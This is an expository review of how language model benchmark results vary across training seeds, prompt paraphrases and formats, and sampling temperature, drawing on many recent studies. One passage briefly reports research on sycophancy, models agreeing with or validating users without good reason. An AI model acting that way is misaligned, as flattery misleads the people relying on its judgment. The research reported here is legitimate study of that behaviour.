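Training runs can agree with each other without being accurate. In the PolyPythias runs, agreement on individual answers peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 after about 1,000 steps, when the models were barely better than guessing. It then fell to about 0.5 as their accuracy rose. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early models agreed because they defaulted to the same wrong answers.

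Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' next-token probabilities rather than their answers. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size and measured the differences using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The models became more similar between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

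This is the clearest evidence that training-seed variance shrinks with size, at least up to 410 million parameters. The five seeds include one of the two outlier runs, so the 410-million-parameter models might have converged further without it. The models converged on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but ended further apart on rare words than they were before training. Scores on a benchmark of obscure facts may therefore vary more between runs than the average divergence suggests.

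Disagreement on individual questions is also expected in theory, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) traces it to calibration. A set of retrained models is calibrated if, whenever 70% of them choose some answer, that answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. If a share q of the models choose the first of two options, two models disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If the set is calibrated, the first option is right with probability q, so a single model is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). Two models from a calibrated set would thus disagree as often as a single model errs, and training-seed variance would shrink exactly as fast as the error rate.

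Madaan and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their models got 23% of the questions wrong on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with 1,838 two-option questions. If the models were calibrated in this sense, two of them would disagree on 23% of the questions. If changes on different questions were also independent, the standard deviation of the score would be the square root of 0.23/(2 × 1,838), or 0.8 percentage points. The measured value was 0.4. On the same assumption of independence, that implies two models would disagree on only about 6% of the questions, so the retrained models seem to share most of their mistakes.

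### Abilities that only some runs learn

Training runs can also differ in whether the model learns an ability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many sudden jumps in ability with scale arise this way. They trained hundreds of tiny models to add numbers, then tested the models on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the results had two peaks, with some runs succeeding and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily see a sudden jump.

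Because training many large models from scratch would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the open Qwen2.5 models. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored in the higher range. However, the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones only two. The larger models also split when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions, so greater size seems to have shifted the split to a smaller share of MMLU data without removing it.

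Variance can also increase with size. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two grammatical rules. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most models with six layers reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they learned the wrong rule. When runs either succeed or fail completely, the variance between them is largest when half succeed, so it can rise with size before it falls.

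Such splits can occur even when loss varies little between runs. In the Qwen experiment, the distribution of training loss across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, but the distribution of MMLU results had two.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of split in models trained from scratch. They tested the PolyPythias models on a simple repetition task, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Some seeds never learned it at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, when some of the network's attention heads began to attend to the right earlier tokens. Larger models reached this point sooner on average, so fewer of them finished training without reaching it. A more difficult ability could presumably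 produce the same split in much larger models, but nobody has trained enough of them to find out.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their effort into training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Repeating this stage costs less than repeating pretraining, so multi-seed results exist for larger models. *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning of a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds, and its success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so these figures exclude any variance from earlier training.

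Scores on individual benchmarks again varied more than averages. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of a standard reinforcement-learning method had average scores between 49.5% and 50.2%, while their scores on the AIME'24 mathematics problems ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. Other behavior can vary even when accuracy barely changes. *QLPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same standard method. Accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but response length had a standard deviation of 12% of its mean. A model's cost and speed can therefore depend on the seed more than its accuracy does.

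Fine-tuning on a narrow task can be less stable than pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark. For pretraining, Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds was smaller than the sampling error. A forecaster therefore can't assume that one figure for seed variance applies to every stage of training.

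### What the variance means for a forecaster

The same training recipe can produce different models, but users of a released model see only one of them. Suppose 70% of training runs would learn to answer a certain question. Apart from sampling variance, the released model will either always answer it correctly or always get it wrong. Variance between training runs therefore appears as fixed differences in the model's performance across tasks, and testing the model repeatedly cannot show how other runs would have turned out.

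Variance between training runs usually adds little error to a forecast of the next model's average score. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the difference between two independently trained models has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from seed variance alone. Luck could then explain a gain of 2 points between releases, but not a gain of 10. Developers may also train several candidates and release the best, which narrows the spread of released scores and raises the expected score.

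Forecasts about a particular ability or failure are much less certain. The next model may lack an ability that most training runs of the same recipe would have produced, or it may fail a question that its predecessor got right. A company that relies on a model for certain tasks has to retest those tasks with each release, even if the new model's average score is higher.

Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so a mistake that comes from training can appear wherever people use the model. Asking three copies the same question and taking the majority answer gives no protection against such a mistake. This also matters for safety claims that assume errors are independent. Separately trained models offer protection only where their mistakes differ, and the PIQA figures suggest that models trained with the same recipe share most of their mistakes.

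## Variance across paraphrases and prompt formats

Everyone who uses a released model gets the same weights, but people phrase their requests differently. Some researchers found that the resulting prompt variance fell steadily with model size within each series of models, while others found no clear trend or an increase. Much of this disagreement arises because they changed different things in the prompt and measured the effect in different ways.

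### One request in two wordings

A paraphrase changes the words of a request, as in Faghih and colleagues' example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" A change of format keeps the words and alters the layout. For example, a multiple-choice question about which of four animals does not lay eggs can list the options on separate lines as (a) chickens, (b) dogs, (c) frogs and (d) turtles, or on a single line as A. chickens, B. dogs, C. frogs, D. turtles.

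*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared these two layouts on a set of questions about pictures. The accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OV, differed by nearly 50 points between them, and its rank moved from second-lowest to first. The egg question comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). There, an even smaller change, replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" above the options, switches the model's answer from dogs to chickens.

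### How researchers make and check the variants

Most researchers have a language model write the paraphrases and then check that the meaning is unchanged. Faghih and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini to change the structure or tone of each question, and discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. They kept a remaining version only if two other models both classified it as equivalent to the original and a program trained to judge whether one sentence implies another found that each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.

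Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a looser standard in *Brittlebench*. They counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt kept all the information needed to find it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard, but the changes included typos, missing words, stray quotation marks and added emotional phrases as well as paraphrases. Rosenthal and colleagues varied only the layout, so they didn't need to check whether the meaning had changed. They combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options, which gives 48 formats.

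### How they measure the effect

The results form a grid with a row for each question and a column for each wording. Averaging each column gives a benchmark score for that wording, and many studies report the standard deviation or range of these scores. Other studies compare the results within each row to measure how much the result on one question changes with the wording.

The two approaches can give opposite impressions, because a benchmark score can stay steady while results on individual questions change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, calls variation in the benchmark score across wordings global variance and variation on a single question across wordings local variance. The gap between the best and worst wording was on average 54% smaller for benchmark scores than for individual questions, because different questions had different best and worst wordings.

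Worst-prompt performance also has two versions, the lowest benchmark score that any single wording produces and the average result when the worst wording is chosen separately for each question. The second is never higher than the first. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used the second version on everyday requests, each with ten paraphrases. Llama-2-70B's answers won 29% of comparisons with GPT-4's on average, but only 9% under the worst wording of each request. The three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, so users cannot learn a general rule for avoiding bad wordings. The worst result tends to fall as researchers test more wordings, so figures based on different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

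Researchers measure changes in rank with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two wordings put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models and found that a single change to the prompt altered the order in 63% of cases. When the prompt contained no worked examples, putting quotation marks or extra line breaks around it lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67. Rank changes depend heavily on how close the models' scores are, so they are a poor guide to any one model's variance.

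### Evidence that sensitivity falls with size

Qin and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models by hiding the words of a question in every possible combination and recording how strongly each model favored the correct answer each time. From this they calculated how much each group of words contributes beyond its smaller parts, which they call an interaction. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone.

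The researchers then made small changes to the prompt template, such as its letter case, and measured how much each large interaction changed relative to its average size. This ratio is 0 for no change and 2 for the largest possible change. The average ratio ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Within each series they compared, larger models were less sensitive on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The pattern also held on open-ended requests when they paraphrased or reordered the instructions.

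Sensitivity depended on more than size. It was also lower after fine-tuning on instructions and when the prompt included a worked example. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, than in ordinary models, even when both used about the same number of parameters per token.

These results are consistent across models, but they concern internal calculations. Between 60% and 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The measure falls as answers become more consistent, but answers also become more consistent as accuracy rises. A fall in the measure therefore doesn't show how quickly the variance in outcomes falls, or whether that variance falls faster than the improvement in mean performance would imply.

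### Evidence of no clear trend, or an increase

Brittlebench covers two commercial and six open-weight models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Added symbols | Added text | Paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
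| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models lose about as much accuracy as open ones when prompts vary. GPT-5 fits this conclusion, since it lost more accuracy than three of the six open models did, although the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 fits less well because it had the smallest average loss. The average loss halved from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, but in the Qwen3 series the middle-sized model lost the most. Losses from typos and spacing fell with size in both series, but only by about a fifth to a quarter when the number of parameters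 grew eight or nine times.

The same researchers also used the law of total variance to split each model's variance into a part between questions and a part within questions, with prompt changes in place of repeated runs. The within-question share, which corrects for the mean, was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones. Larger open models were therefore not clearly steadier than expected from their higher means, while the commercial models were steadier for their level of ability. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these shares include some sampling variance.

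Rosenthal and colleagues tested models in all 48 formats on V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution pictures. With increasing model size, the spread in accuracy across formats shrank much faster than error in one series and grew in another. For Qwen2.5-VL, they report that the accuracy deviation across formats fell from 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.6 at 32 billion, while the average error rate fell from 22.6% to 19.5%. (The lowest and highest scores they list for the smaller Qwen model are 9.1 points apart.) For Gemma-3, the deviation rose from 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.9 at 27 billion, while the average error rate fell from 65.6% to 54.9%. Between GPT-5.2 nano and mini, error fell by a quarter while the range stayed at 4.2 points.

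Tokenization is one cause of format sensitivity that has little to do with model size. A model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, may join a bracket to the letter after it, so that "(A" becomes one token. Several models lost accuracy when this happened. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and Gemma-3 varied least across formats in the main comparison of seven models. Tokenizer differences can easily outweigh the effect of size when researchers compare models from different series.

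In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or validate their views without good reason. They presented each situation to nine open-weight models in eight versions and counted how often two versions led to different verdicts. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to the version on average, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Because only one model was that large, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

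Two studies from 2024 did much to spread the idea that scale does not make models less sensitive to wording. Cao and colleagues reported that the standard deviation across wordings rose from 0.133 for Llama-2 7B to 0.163 for 13B, then dipped to 0.156 for 70B. However, the average win rate rose from 19.5% for the smallest model to 29.2% for the largest, and in that range a higher average also raises the largest possible standard deviation. As a share of that maximum, the spread was 0.34 for both the 7B and the 70B model. Worst-prompt performance improved from 5.4% to 9.4%, proportionally more than the average did. Whether Llama-2 got worse, stayed level or got better with scale therefore depends on the measure. Gemma became more sensitive even after correcting for the maximum, with the spread rising from 0.33 of the maximum at 2 billion parameters to 0.41 at 7 billion.

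Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied task difficulty, avoidance of questions and stability across prompts in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They found that questions people find easy are also easier for models, but that even larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions where users could rely on them. The "less reliable" in the title refers to this finding about difficulty, so it is not evidence that rewording affects larger models more.

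### Models with equal accuracy

Models with similar average accuracy can differ in how reliably they answer reworded questions. Faghih and colleagues define a model's reliable share as the share of questions it gets right under every wording tested. On GSM8K, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of one another, but their reliable shares differed by up to 11.1 points. Across five benchmarks, the researchers found 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points. In 40 of these pairs, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share, though the difference was statistically clear in only 16. The gap in reliable share was larger than the gap in accuracy in 87% of the pairs, but this is less surprising because the researchers chose pairs with small accuracy gaps.

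The clearest example is Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models of the same size whose mean MMLU scores across wordings were within 0.1 points of each other. The share of questions answered correctly under all five wordings was 10.0 points higher for Llama 3, while the share answered correctly under at least one of the five was 9.3 points higher for Llama 3.1. The two models resemble agents A and B from the first section, except that the variation comes from wording rather than chance.

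Some of this variation would occur even if nobody changed the wording. As a control, Faghih and colleagues reran models on 902 GSM8K questions with identical prompts at temperature zero. The share of outcomes that flipped between right and wrong ranged from 1.2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 2.3% for Gemma-3 4B. Each question had about seven wordings, so these flips changed the estimated success probability of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. Some questions may therefore count as sensitive to wording only because of this noise.

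A second control used temperature 0.7 and compared answers to different wordings with repeated answers to the same wording. Answers disagreed more across wordings than across repeats in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 17.2% of the time when the wording changed and 6.6% when it didn't. The chance that two answers differ in correctness is twice the within-task variance, so sampling accounts for about 40% of the variance here and wording for about 60%.

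The chance that all five attempts succeeded fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points when the attempts used five different wordings instead of repeating one. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, therefore overstates reliability for a group of users who each phrase the request differently if it is measured on a single prompt.

### Do different measures explain the conflict?

Faghih and colleagues' data extend the earlier test on MMLU to four more benchmarks. The table again averages over steps from one model to the next larger one in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 series. The gap is the difference between success under at least one of five wordings and success under all five. The last column gives the beta model's prediction for the larger models if s stays the same.

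| Benchmark | Error rate (%) | Gap (points) | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 59.2 → 51.1 | 45.9 → 45.2 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K | 14.3 → 7.4 | 23.8 → 14.1 | 13.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 19.3 → 10.9 | 22.8 → 15.6 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | 32.3 → 24.1 | 33.4 → 29.2 | 28.0 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 31.7 → 25.2 | 22.3 → 17.2 | 19.4 |

The gap shrank more slowly than the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, error fell by 48% and the gap by 41%. After the correction for the mean, the gap is about a point larger than predicted on three benchmarks and about two points smaller on the other two. These averages have no error bars, so differences of this size may be noise. There is no sign of a general lag beyond what a rising mean produces by itself.

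The choice of measure thus explains much of the conflict, including most of the apparent rise for Llama-2. It doesn't explain the opposite trends in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, which Rosenthal and colleagues measured the same way. More computation doesn't always make a model more consistent, either. When Faghih and colleagues let Qwen3 8B reason before answering, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points but its reliable share fell by 4.4.

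### Do the variants change the difficulty or the meaning?

Typos can make a prompt harder to read without removing any information, so part of the loss in Brittlebench may come from the task being harder. With true paraphrases, all but one of the eight models, GPT-5, lost 1.2 points or less. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier because they use more standard language. In that case, the small losses would understate the effect of rewording by real users.

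SyPS is further from a test of paraphrasing because some of its versions add that the user is distressed or wants reassurance, and one tells the model to judge independently. A model that changes its verdict in that last version may be following the instruction. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also includes variants that add ambiguity or unrelated background. It reports a "scaling law" in which higher average performance goes with a smaller spread across variants, but this isn't evidence about model size because it compares 12,000 instructions given to a single model, Qwen-plus.

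Some faulty paraphrases remain even after careful checks, and they matter most for the best models. Human annotators disagreed with 2.3% of the GSM8K paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues had accepted. If such errors occur at random, a question with six paraphrases has about a 13% chance of having at least one faulty one. Not every faulty paraphrase would change a model's result, but the variation they cause does not shrink as models improve, so variance could seem to level off while the error rate on the original questions keeps falling.

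### Are the effects artefacts of scoring?

An automatic scorer may mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, using both conventional scoring and a language model as judge. On multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. The judge checks whether the model's written answer matches the correct one.

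For Gemma-2 on ARC, conventional scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 when a judge scored the answers. Across four open-weight models, using the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, the judge and the conventional scorer gave similar results because the conventional scorer already recognized equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the evaluation rather than the models.

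That conclusion holds for benchmark scores but not for individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of questions received the same verdict under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC and 73% over all six benchmarks. The spread in scores can still be small because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

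Scoring could also create a false trend with size. If smaller models more often answer in the wrong format, a strict scorer makes them look more sensitive than they are, and part of the apparent benefit of scale is just better compliance with the format. Hua and colleagues didn't compare sizes, so the strength of this effect is unknown. It may influence the results of Qin and colleagues, whose measure starts from the probability of one answer token. It is less likely to explain the results for image models, because Rosenthal and colleagues checked for failures to follow instructions and found that these didn't account for what they saw.

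### Training models to ignore wording

Sadrieh fine-tuned four models, from two families at two sizes, to test whether developers can reduce prompt variance separately from improving the mean. The simplest of several methods trains on many wordings of each instruction. Others penalize differences between the model's outputs across wordings, or push its internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together. These methods raised accuracy but did not reliably lower the variance on individual questions.

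Sadrieh's own approach changes how the model learns from the different wordings. Each wording produces a gradient, a list of adjustments, one for each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their size. One method, Prompt-TIES, keeps only the largest adjustments from each wording, chooses for each parameter the direction in which the adjustments have the larger total size, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A second method, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random instead of the smallest ones.

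In models where training adjusted all the parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual questions with little loss of accuracy. Prompt variance can therefore fall without a rise in the mean. The maximum possible variance depends on the mean, so it barely changed either, and the improvement is a real gain in consistency. The models still gave about as many wrong answers as before. More questions had the same result under every wording, but some of those results were wrong.

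## Variance from sampling and temperature

Even when the weights and the prompt are fixed, random token choice can make a model's answers differ. How much they differ depends on the temperature and on how far the top-scoring token is ahead of the alternatives.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model's calculation ends with a score y_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax formula divides each score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, write it as:

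P_i = exp(y_i/T) / Σ_j exp(y_j/T)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are used as they are. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal chances. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by d, the less likely one has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(d/T)):

| Gap between the scores (d) | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | T = 2.0 |
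|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.25% | 0.98% | 4.7% |

A model with larger gaps therefore varies less at the same temperature. This is a reason to expect sampling variance to fall with scale, because larger models have lower loss and so put more probability on the token that actually comes next. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the odds between them stay close to 50/50 at any ordinary temperature, and some ties are legitimate because a sentence can often continue in several good ways.

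The chance of drawing at least one unlikely token grows with the length of the answer. If the logit gap between two tokens is 6 at each of 1,000 positions, the chance of never drawing the less likely token is 83% at T = 0.7, 8% at T = 1.0 and about 0.005% at T = 1.3. Many unlikely tokens are harmless, since they may only replace a word with a synonym. But a single one near the start, such as a wrong sign in the first line of a calculation, can make every later line wrong.

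Real vocabularies also have a long tail of unsuitable tokens. Suppose 100,000 of them each score 15 below the right one. The chance of sampling one of them is 0.005% at T = 0.7, 3% at T = 1.0 and 49% at T = 1.3, so a modest rise in temperature can turn coherent text into nonsense.

### Temperature and model size

Li and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, in groups of 1–4, 6–13 and 40–80 billion parameters. On an instruction-following test, scores barely changed up to a temperature of 1. They then dropped abruptly between 1.0 and 1.3 for the small models and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the medium ones, and more moderately between 1.6 and 1.9 for the large ones. In summarization, the medium models' scores held steady until about 1.7, and the large models showed no clear drop. In translation, the researchers describe comparable declines at all sizes.

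These results suggest that larger models tolerate more randomness, but the groups also differ in model family. The small group consists of Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 models, and the large group contains Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, including several sizes from the same family. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows eight of the thirteen.

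| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 (%) | At 1.0 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 |

Model size explains little here. The smallest Qwen3 model stayed as accurate, while a Llama model nearly five times as large lost much of its accuracy. Hermes-3 lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same pretrained base but different later training. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but sampling error can't account for a loss of 38 points.

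Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that reached the length limit or never stated a result, as one would expect if sampling unlikely tokens had led the text off track. Discarding the least likely tokens before each draw recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues did this in all their main runs, so their models might otherwise have failed at lower temperatures. Even Gemma-3-12B, one of the steadier models, lost 39 points at a temperature of 1.5.

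These experiments show how high the temperature can go before a model's accuracy collapses. That temperature doesn't measure variance, since the maximum possible variance at 3.3% accuracy is only 0.03. It also matters less at the usual default temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, where the average effect is often small. Renze's *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant change in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1.

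### Reasoning models

A lower temperature is not always safer for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), low temperatures make these models more likely to get stuck repeating nearly the same steps, so developers usually recommend 0.6 to 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compared six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Low temperatures were preferable overall, but the reasoning model gpt-oss:20b did better as the temperature rose, and two Gemma 4 models barely changed.

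In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the effect of temperature depended on model size when reasoning models were compressed to an extreme level, about 2 bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 16–17% accuracy at both settings and looped or ran out of space almost every time.

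Long reasoning also gives unlikely tokens more chances to appear. La Rosa found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by 10 points with reasoning on and by under 3 points with it off, although the test with reasoning used only 25 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, and changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. They draw no conclusion about size and tested no temperature above 1, so it remains unclear whether larger reasoning models tolerate more randomness. Users cannot test this themselves where a provider fixes the temperature.

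### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. These differences arise because a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

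Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order of additions to the varying size of the batches in which servers process requests. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes.

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so different texts do not necessarily mean different results. With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

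Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems was 9.2 and 4.6 points for the two reasoning models, and under 2 points for the other two. With 32-bit numbers, it was practically zero for all four.

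The reasoning models often had near ties between their top two tokens. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% on one setup, while "have" led by 0.01 percentage points on another. The reasoning models' answers could also run to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the others, so a switched token could affect more of the text. A more capable kind of model can therefore be less repeatable at temperature zero, though this comparison is between kinds of training, not model sizes.

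### Repeatable but wrong

At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to a question every time, apart from rounding effects, so its success probability on that question is either 0 or 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, estimated success probabilities on individual questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically from 1,500 answers each. They tested four models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on code, mathematics and questions about people's beliefs. As the temperature rises, a model becomes less likely to correctly answer the questions it gets right at temperature zero. On the questions it gets wrong at temperature zero, its success probability rises to a peak and then falls.

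The model fails many easy questions in the second group every time at temperature zero, because the top-scoring tokens lead to a wrong answer. With a little randomness, it answers them correctly in a large share of attempts.

In terms of the law of total variance, temperature zero moves all the variance from within tasks to between tasks, and the total stays the same if the mean does. A high pass^k (the rate at which all k runs succeed) then shows only that the model repeats its successes on that exact prompt. The user also loses disagreement between runs as a warning sign, because agreement no longer indicates that the model's probabilities strongly favor one answer.

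### How much of the swing comes from small tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran their nine reasoning models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. Results varied most on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 questions. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation, which would be 9.1 points even if all 30 AIME questions were independent coin tosses. It is a plausible gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which is typically 3.7 standard deviations. In their main results, the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 8 points on AIME'24 and below 2 on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

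The effect of the number of questions can be separated from the model's own variability. If the draws on different questions are independent, the variance of a score is the within-task variance divided by the number of questions, so squaring the published standard deviation and multiplying by the number of questions gives the within-task variance. The table shows the result for two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, models trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. AIME'25 is the following year's set of 30 problems.

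| Test | Parameters | Mean ± standard deviation (%) | Within-task variance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 1.5 billion | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 0.069 | 0.34 |
| AIME'24 | 7 billion | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| AIME'25 | 1.5 billion | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 0.081 | 0.47 |
| AIME'25 | 7 billion | 39.0 ± 5.9 | 0.104 | 0.44 |
| AMC'23 | 1.5 billion | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 0.061 | 0.30 |
| AMC'23 | 7 billion | 91.5 ± 2.7 | 0.029 | 0.37 |

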